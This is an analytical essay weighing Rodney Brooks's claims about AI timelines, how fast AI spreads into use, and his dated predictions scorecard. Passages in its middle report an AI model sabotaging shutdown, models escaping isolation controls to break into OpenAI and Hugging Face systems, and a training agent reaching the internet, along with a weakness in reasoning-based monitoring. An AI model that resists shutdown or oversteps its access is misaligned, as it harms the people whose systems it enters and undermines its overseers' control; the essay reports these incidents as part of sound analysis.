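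Brooks had written that we have no real idea how to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that experts feel this way whether a technology is fifty years off or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Most people know less than the leading researchers, so they learn of a breakthrough even later. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools, even though tools improve. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had barely managed five years earlier.

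A commenter on the essay makes a related point with a 20-sided die. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years, and it remains 20 years until the breakthrough happens. An expert who says "about 20 years" every year is right about the average each time. But the chance of a breakthrough within the next ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is too high to ignore.

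Yudkowsky chose examples in which the experts were too pessimistic. A reader of Brooks's essay offered an example of excessive optimism. In the 1950s physicists understood nuclear fusion and had built hydrogen bombs, and people expected fusion power soon, but no fusion power station sells electricity today. History therefore supports a wide range of dates for AGI rather than an early one. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can predict the timing, which counts against confident forecasts that AGI is near as well as those that it is far away.

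He also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, one naming a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other a score of 80% or 90% on Levesque's questions about pronouns. Yudkowsky took the silence as evidence that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress. That seems fair, but the two who answered were right. Programs reached 90% on the pronoun questions in 2019, after the two years were up.

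Yudkowsky's main prediction has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, art and driving among the tasks that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that AI's success at them did not produce agreement that AGI was near. Patel and Erdil still disagreed widely even after the mathematical results of 2026. Yudkowsky also imagined the heads of major AI groups still mocking the fear of catastrophe shortly before AGI arrived. That detail has aged badly, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI on 30 November 2026. But even these calls did not alarm everyone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the OpenAI chief's warning to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

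### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the leading AI textbook, replied to Brooks by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* in October 2019. He also listed several arguments that he thought hardly deserved an answer, including one that worries about superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity can be infinite. Russell did not attribute this argument to anyone, but Brooks had written that "nothing in the Universe is without limit".

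Brooks's statement is true, but it does not specify where the limit is. The speed of light, for example, is a limit about 300,000 times the speed of a rifle bullet. Physics also limits computing. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. The physical limit would allow about 7 million erasures for each of those operations. Engineers may never get near this limit, but it gives no reason to think that machines must stop at the human level.

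Russell answers people who think superintelligence is too far off to worry about by comparing it to an asteroid. If astronomers found one that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it, because nobody could say how long that would take. Yudkowsky borrows a similar example from Russell, about aliens who will land in thirty years.

Brooks gave a good reply to these comparisons in 2017, when a reader brought up global warming. He wrote that scientists had data on warming, but that there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. If people acted on every danger they could imagine, he added, fear would paralyse them. In Russell's story astronomers have already seen the asteroid, whereas the dispute in 2017 was over whether there was any evidence. But Brooks went too far in saying that there was none at all. He had told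 another reader that people are machines made of biomolecules, and that we could in principle build other machines as intelligent. It would be odd if no machine could be even slightly more intelligent than people. There is also far more evidence in 2026, including AI's results in mathematics.

Brooks and Russell both compare AI to animals. Brooks points out that people have lived with horses and put them to work for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. Russell mentions chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories than people but survive only because people let them. Horses are stronger than people but less intelligent, so they are a good comparison for a powerful machine that people can outwit, but a machine more intelligent than people would put them in the chimpanzees' position.

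Brooks and Russell also disagree about the paper-clip machine. Russell replies to Brooks that if the machine's best plan harms people, whoever set its goal must have left out something people value, so the harm doesn't count against the plan. A reader had made much the same point to Brooks in 2017. Brooks replied that to trick people, the machine would have to understand what they want. The reader accepted this but said the machine would still have no reason to care, and Brooks did not answer.

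Brooks's defenders can say that Russell's argument applies only to a machine that pursues a fixed goal, and that nobody has shown that language models do. This is a much better objection than the charge of magic. As Slate Star Codex points out, Russell does not assume swarms of tiny robots or a sudden leap in ability. He also argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and researchers can look for this mechanism. In 2025 Palisade Research told several models to let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, while several other models never did. This is weak support for Russell, since o3 may have learned in training to finish its tasks no matter what, but results like this can count for or against his argument.

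### Telling the two kinds of claim apart

A claim about future AI is worth investigating if it describes a mechanism, a measurement or a physical limit, because a critic can check these. OpenAI made such a claim on 1 September 2026, when it said in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its own model, and "many" and "well-protected" are vague. But an outside tester could give Astra fifty well-defended systems and count how many it breaks into, and OpenAI would be wrong if Astra broke into none.

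OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). It does not describe how people would lose control of a system whose goals match theirs, or what would count as "vastly beyond". Because the system only "may" be beyond control, no observation could conflict with the claim. Brooks's complaint fits it well. The claim may still be true, and it may be a reason to be careful, but nobody can use it to decide when to stop.

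According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants laboratories to use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of a model's average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. By DeepMind's formula, using a hundred times Chinchilla's computation lowers perplexity only from 7.0 to 6.1, so a small error in setting the threshold could allow a much larger model than anyone intended. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should be.

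Sceptics should also give evidence for their claims. Russell criticised a report in which a group of AI researchers said, without evidence, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He compared the researchers to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

### Hollywood scenarios

The sixth error Brooks describes is changing one thing about the future and leaving the rest of the world as it is. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated phone to call a robot almost indistinguishable from a woman.

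Changing one thing at a time is a sensible way to work out its effect, and economists often do it, but treating the result as a forecast is an error. Brooks thinks people who fear superintelligence make this error by imagining that it arrives in today's world. He wrote that long before there was a machine that wanted to destroy humanity, there would be a somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent one, before that a really grumpy one, and before that an annoying one. People would change both the machines and the world along the way, so they would not face a sudden shock.

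By this standard, the story about Newton is itself a Hollywood scenario. Newton sees a finished phone without having lived through the invention of batteries, the telegraph or radio. If he had, he would have known that the phone needed charging and could not make gold. People who watch AI develop will likewise learn many of its limits, so AI should seem less like magic to them than the phone did to Newton.

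Gradual progress gives people useful warnings only if weaker machines show the same faults as stronger ones, people notice the faults and agree that they matter, and the repairs also work on the next machine. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whom Brooks praised in 2017 for arguing against hysteria, later proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that canaries help only if they appear well before AGI.

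### Did people adapt in 2026?

Events in 2026 support Brooks's claim that people would respond, since legislators acted before anyone had built a superintelligence. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the European Union's AI Act. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

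The laboratories responded faster, usually after something had gone wrong. In July OpenAI suspended access to an internal model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model had failed in new ways that weren't caught by the tests run before its release to staff. The company used those failures to write better tests, much as Brooks would have expected.

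A more serious incident followed when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run on hold and separating risky work from the internet more strictly. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

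Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out a weakness in this plan. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing.

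OpenAI announced all this on 18 August. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company paused training again, until 1 October. So the summer repairs had not prevented a similar failure a month later, although this one seems to have done much less harm.

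OpenAI then went further, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside OpenAI. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no specific incident had prompted the delay. Landymore reports that Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

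Yudkowsky had predicted that institutions which ignored a danger beforehand would also respond badly to a warning. OpenAI responded better than that, because it accepted long delays and large costs. But, as Russell told the psychologist Steven Pinker, a safety culture consists of people who point out what could go wrong. Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with the risks of AI, so there was no need to draw attention to them. Some of the people who designed these safeguards were worried about machines pursuing the wrong goals, a fear that Brooks called "just plain dumb".

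It is more doubtful that the responses kept pace. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by about 9% during Anthropic's 14-day wait and about 26-fold between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of 2028, when the audits begin. That rate may not last, and agents that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But the laboratories paused for only weeks, and mostly to repair faults that had already appeared. Brooks was right that people would get warnings and act on them. So far the failures have been small enough to learn from, but his argument gives no reason to expect that the next one will also be small enough.

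## How fast AI spreads into use

People have less time to adjust to AI if it moves quickly from laboratories into ordinary use. Two of the errors Brooks listed in 2017 concern this speed. The first, described by Amara's law, is expecting too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. The second is expecting equipment to spread as fast as software.

### Amara's law and its missing dates

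Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future in California, stated his law in 1978, according to Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026). Brooks illustrates it with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely. It first used GPS in a war in 1991, distrusted it through the 1990s and nearly cancelled the programme several times. Today GPS also synchronises the US electricity grid, times stock trades and helps farmers decide which seed to plant where, all uses its designers had not considered.

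Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers an economic reason for each half of the law. In the short run, forecasters overlook the dull obstacles between a working product and a paying customer. For example, the company VideaHealth sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists wanted its coloured overlays mainly to show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling, which the company could learn only from dentists. In the long run, forecasters miss the combined effect of many people's separate decisions. MP3 compression worked long before anyone had a good legal way to sell the files. Licensing deals, portable players and subscription payments followed over about two decades and together produced streaming, which nobody had designed at the outset.

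Neither Amara nor Brooks said when the short run ends, so the law is hard to test. It holds if forecasts of a technology's effect are too high until some year and too low afterwards. If that can be any year, forecasts that have always been too high fit the law because the year may still lie ahead, and forecasts that have always been too low fit because it may already have passed. Only forecasts that go from too low to too high would contradict the law.

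In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted an older maxim that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Unlike Amara's law, it gives specific periods, so forecasts can contradict it. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI agents' time horizon at the end of the year looked much too low within weeks. Brooks's 2004 forecast that people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets by 2024 was about 20,000 times too high. Both forecasts were about what a technology can do, whereas Amara's law is about its effects, so a fair test of the law would need many dated forecasts of effects. In 2017 Brooks asked how long the long term is, but answered only that people were grossly underestimating its length for AI.

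### Why equipment spreads slowly

Brooks compared deployment at Facebook with deployment in factories. In 2017 Facebook could add features almost hourly and withdraw any that failed. Factories change much more slowly. Most run on programmable logic controllers, introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays and still programmed as if they were networks of relays. Changing a production line may take weeks of consultants' time and then a team to rewire it. One large manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

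Brooks's argument that AI spreads slowly is a good one where people have to replace equipment, such as cars and factory robots. If owners replace a twentieth of all cars each year, it would take ten years for half the cars on the road to be driverless, even if every new car were driverless from tomorrow. The argument is much weaker for language models, which run in data centres and reach people through phones and computers they already own.

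### Brooks's four time scales

On 1 August 2026 Brooks put numbers on the long term in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that people make outrageously wrong predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Brooks's duration | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| New research ideas | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Neural networks |
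| Hype | No fixed figure, but often very fast | Advertisements for AI agents |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux, driverless cars |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Domestic electricity, shipping containers |

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. By 1960 Bernard Widrow had established the kind that today's networks still use. Researchers then took years to develop networks that could learn to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and such networks did not overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. Language models came a decade later. Brooks writes that once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements arrive every six months or so, and people can mistake that pace for that of the whole process.

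Hype about AI spreads much faster than deployment. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on them was for agents. By contrast, Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 he could order a driverless taxi in San Francisco, but such cars were still a tiny share of the city's traffic. *Deployment at scale takes decades* adds an example from Brooks's own research. In 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot that recognises a place it has visited before can correct its map. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and Brooks's current company depends on it.

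The division is useful because it helps readers avoid a common mistake, such as inferring from the release of a new model every few months that hospitals will soon reorganise their work. The durations are less reliable, because Brooks chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out and has no rule for when each duration begins and ends. Container shipping, for instance, began in 1956, and most large trading countries had container ports by the early 1980s, so it is doubtful that it took over 50 years to reshape trade.

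A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter. He replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake. But the reader was asking about a trend, and economists have found one. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, which supports Brooks's general view, but they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

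### Does software take 20 years to scale up?

Brooks bases his figure for software on Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969, and Linux, a free version begun in 1991. He notes that Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. But Microsoft sold the main competing system, so it had more reason than most companies to wait. Android phones, which run on Linux, had been on sale since 2008. Operating systems are also slow to spread, because a firm that switches may have to replace its programs.

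People needed only a web browser to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, as Tech.eu reports in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products in September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Many people use both companies' products, so the figures overlap, and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month.

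If scaling up means that a billion people use a product regularly, OpenAI did it in less than four years, so Brooks's figure of 20 years is wrong for chatbots. Facebook also took less than 20 years, opening in 2004 and passing a billion monthly users in 2012. Brooks's essay warns against adding research time to deployment time, so he could not consistently defend his figure by counting from the first language models or the first neural networks.

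Brooks's explanation holds up better than his number. He says that software spreads slowly because businesses wait to see how others get on with it and people don't want to change how they work. User counts don't measure either factor. There are exceptions, including his own company, Robust AI, which he says changed course within a few months because of coding agents. But it is a small firm run by computer scientists, and a bank or a hospital has far more to reorganise.

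### From access to economic effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have objected to using such counts as evidence of rapid change. In September 2025, a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, criticised a popular chart of how fast ChatGPT reached 100 million users. The chart compared ChatGPT's first two months with the early growth of social networks, which are not much use until other people join. Narayanan and Kapoor added that ChatGPT had apparently taken about another year to reach 200 million. Growth since then has been much faster than that pace suggested, but they were right that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

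"Adoption" can mean access, regular use, changed working practice or a measured economic effect. Almost everyone with an internet connection now has access to AI chatbots in countries where the companies offer them, but access can greatly exceed use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, according to the same guide.

The figures of a billion users or more count everyone who uses AI regularly, so a person who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as one who works with AI all day. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, reports that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. Use at work has almost certainly grown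 since, so these figures give a rough idea of the gap between how many people use AI and how much of their work it assists, but they don't measure that gap today.

### What happened to programmers' output

Programming offers the best evidence on working practice and output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

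| Measure of a developer's output | Multiple after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The researchers think people are the bottleneck, since they still review the code and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it, *X*, with human effort, *H*. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

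(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The −3 comes from the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* then raises output by 21%. Making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays at 1.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

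This is strong evidence that a large gain in coding does not bring an equal gain in finished software. The benefit may still be larger than 30%, because one release can now contain more improvements than before. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money.

Employment figures also suggest a modest effect. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In New York, companies that announce mass layoffs can tick a box to say that AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect anyway,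 because firms tend to respond to AI by hiring fewer people. Three points a year is a large effect on one profession within four years of ChatGPT's release, but it falls far short of reshaping the economy.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing methods, such as language models, from building useful products, people's decisions to use those products, and the wider spread of that use.

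Their conclusion is close to Brooks's, but they base it more on what causes the delay than on how long past technologies took to spread. Users have to learn what a tool is good for, firms have to reorganise, and legislators may have to change the law. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks are well known. Knowing the causes is more useful than knowing how long past delays lasted, because it shows what would have to change for AI to spread faster.

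It also makes their position hard to refute with news about AI's abilities. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said this was no reason to agree with them, since they had predicted slow effects even if AI kept improving quickly. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 are not evidence against their view, though rapid change in how most firms work would be.

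In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to programming, which they describe as a sandwich: people decide what to build, the code gets written, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. They argue that AI has shortened only the middle step, and cite the GitHub study's eightfold rise in lines of code and 30% rise in releases. But the eightfold rise is for agents that work alongside a developer, and those agents raised releases by 20%, not 30%. The 20% figure fits their argument slightly better.

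They have also become more cautious about the possibility that AI will improve itself, which is now an important exception to the prediction of slow change. In the 2025 guide they argued that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework "unless and until" self-improvement brings a break. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI.

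### Could AI speed up its own spread?

Their opponents think this exception may soon apply. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that an AI system able to develop its own successor would "utterly transform the economy". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual early effects would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair point because slow adoption of today's models is only indirect evidence about much more capable ones.

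Faster research alone would not let AI transform the economy within a decade. Suppose Brooks's periods follow one another, with 15 years for research, 20 for deployment and 50 for reshaping the economy. If AI made research instantaneous, the total would fall only from 85 years to 70, so AI would also have to shorten the other two periods. It might do so because, unlike electricity, it could do some of the work of its own deployment. Much of that work falls to programmers and office staff, and an AI agent could convert a firm's old records, connect a new program to the existing ones and train employees to use it.

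So far, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from inside AI laboratories. OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of its research tasks, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. But Kapoor and colleagues report that when leading agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. Outside the laboratories, the most direct test is the GitHub study, which found that people still limited how much software came out.

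That limit could loosen. Demirer and colleagues say this depends partly on whether AI comes to write code that needs less review, or takes over more of the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better models will make much difference, because people can insist on remaining responsible for what they deliver. But they also say that today's AI is too unreliable for a firm to release important code without checking it, and better models could be more reliable. If agents' unchecked code came to cause fewer failures than code people had reviewed, a firm would save time and money by dropping the review, though liability laws might still require one. Drug trials would remain slow because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

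## Brooks's dated predictions and how they were scored

Amara's law is hard to test because it doesn't say when the short run ends. Brooks (2018) avoided this problem in *My Dated Predictions*, a blog post of 1 January, by giving each of his forecasts a year so that people could hold him to it. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explained that he had wanted to slow down expectations, such as the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

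The post has three lists. One covers self-driving cars, along with electric and flying ones. The others cover robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks used three labels:

- NET 2028 (no earlier than) means that something will not happen before 2028.
- BY 2020 means that it will happen by the end of 2020.
- NIML (not in my lifetime) means that it will not happen before 2050.

Some predictions give a window, with both a NET and a BY date. When a date arrives, Brooks marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has occasionally called a NET prediction too optimistic even though it was accurate, because the predicted event still seemed far off years later.

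### The AI and robotics list

Of the 14 items on this list, six are about robots, six are about the opinions of researchers, journalists and investors, and only two are about what software would be able to do. The table gives the main items with Brooks's verdicts up to the summer of 2026, when he reprinted the lists for the last time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

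| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press says the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Some stories said AI had disappointed; deep learning then grew |
| Investors want more than "X + deep learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Hard to date |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Language models, which are deep learning |
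| Conversational agent with long-term context | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | Chatbots with limited memory on sale by 2025 |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | Lab date right, others open | No demonstration that Brooks accepts |
| Robot that carries a package from van to hallway | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right | A staged film in 2019, no deployment |
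| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right | Laboratory demonstrations of single tasks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Suction grippers improved, hands much less |

### The end of deep learning

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) decided that the popular press had met his 2020 deadline for saying that the era of deep learning was over. A year earlier, he had judged that reporters were close to saying this but had not yet done so. His main evidence for the change was an article in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That is a weaker claim, so a strict scorer would have marked the prediction wrong.

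The prediction was also about journalists, so it could have been right even if they were wrong about deep learning, but Brooks shared their view. In the same scorecard he compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a ouija board and wrote that its random rants would keep it out of "any serious product". ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3, came out less than two years later. He also wrote that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did not advance AI at all and that its long-term impact was unclear. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

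### The next big thing

Brooks predicted that sometime between 2023 and 2027 people would generally agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He added that somebody would already be working on it in 2018 and that papers about it would already exist. In January 2024 he said it had arrived in 2023, as language models. The paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in June 2017.

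The date and the remark about existing papers both look impressive, though Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date. But the prediction said "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. Brooks recognized this problem in January 2022, before he scored the prediction, when he named transformers as a candidate and complained that every candidate so far was derived from deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else came along. Nothing else did, but he still graded the prediction favorably.

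His best defence is his argument a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, that ChatGPT had much more mechanism in it than a plain deep network (Brooks, 2023). He suggested that one might even class it as neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rules and symbols and was then his favourite candidate. But in his January 2026 scorecard he described language models as built on the same kind of network, with more layers. People agreed that something big had happened in 2023, so he was right about that half of the prediction. The other half should have stayed open until the end of 2027.

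Brooks's prediction that a replacement for deep learning will emerge by 2027 will probably fail. One of his newer predictions is that no clear winner will have emerged by 2036 among replacements for the artificial neurons used in today's networks. If he is right about that, the most likely source of a replacement for deep learning won't produce one by 2027, though one could still come from somewhere else.

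### The conversational agent

Brooks made the opposite mistake with conversational agents, marking a prediction wrong when he had a good case that it was right. He had given 2025 as the deployment date for an agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. In January 2024 he said that ChatGPT had met the second condition but not the first, because the only memory it could update was the text of the current conversation.

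Brooks's comment was soon out of date. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT the following month and offered it to most subscribers from April 2024. A year later, ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past conversations. Google and Anthropic were selling similar features by the end of 2025. Brooks did not revise his comment in January 2025, and in January 2026 he marked the prediction as too optimistic. He wrote that language models would need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

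The 2018 wording requires neither. A chatbot that remembers in November that a user was changing jobs in June is carrying long-term context, even if it has to look up a note. On that reading, Brooks got the year exactly right. The argument for his stricter verdict is that these memories were patchy. A chatbot might retrieve the new job but miss that the user had hated it. GPT-5 also scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test that Hendrycks and colleagues based on human abilities. "Partly right" would have been the fairest mark. Brooks instead compared the products with an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", a much harder standard than the one he set in 2018.

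Brooks scored his prediction about the next big thing in AI generously but his prediction about a conversational agent harshly, so his scoring is not simply self-serving. In both cases, the problem was wording that left him to decide afterwards what counted.

### Robots for homes, deliveries and care

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up best. He said that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He compares the task to what three- and four-year-olds do when they walk into a strange house, climb the stairs and open a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, some of which do climb steps, because, he said, their fast-moving legs make them unsafe around children and they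 can do nothing useful once they arrive. The prediction mentioned only navigation, so requiring the robot to be useful adds a condition.

In July he wrote that his dates for home products, NET 2030 and NET 2035, were "in real danger" because there had still been no demonstration. Read literally, this makes no sense, because a NET 2030 prediction becomes safer the longer nothing happens. Brooks seems to think of the year as roughly when the product will arrive, but to score it only as the earliest year it could. This explains how he can get so many NET predictions right and still conclude that he was too optimistic.

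The package delivery prediction is hard to score because it is unclear what counts as a demonstration. Brooks points to a 2019 film, made by a car manufacturer and a robot company, in which a humanoid gets out of a van and takes a package to a front step. The film came six years before his earliest date for a laboratory demonstration. He dismisses it as theatre because the pavement was wide, with one electric scooter in the way and only three steps to climb. He is probably right not to count it, since the prediction required the robot to put the package inside the door. But a looser scorer might have counted it, and Brooks never said how reliable a demonstration had to be.

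The prediction about elderly people is clearer. It requires one robot that can help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In January Brooks said a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single tasks, and in July he said none of these worked repeatedly. He had expected governments to fund the basic research, given how many people now in middle age will need care, but they did not. Light robots are safer if they fall but too weak to support a person, and today's robots can't sense and control force well enough to support someone comfortably. Brooks doubts that machine learning will solve these problems, because he thinks they lie in materials and mechanical design.

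### Humanoids and dancing

Brooks argues that the dances and somersaults of humanoid robots do not contradict these verdicts. He says such a robot has used reinforcement learning to practise one routine on one hard floor. It does not sense its surroundings as it performs, so a towel on the floor could make it fail. The performance is evidence of good motors and balance, but it is poor evidence that the robot can cross a room it has never seen, because the routine was designed to make sensing unnecessary.

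Remote control adds to the confusion. Brooks (2025) describes a 2023 party where a humanoid served drinks and joked with the guests while a waiter stared at it open-mouthed. When Brooks told her that a person was operating it remotely, she said "Thank God". He says that every live demonstration of humanoids handling objects still relies on a remote operator, although companies also publish videos of humanoids working without one.

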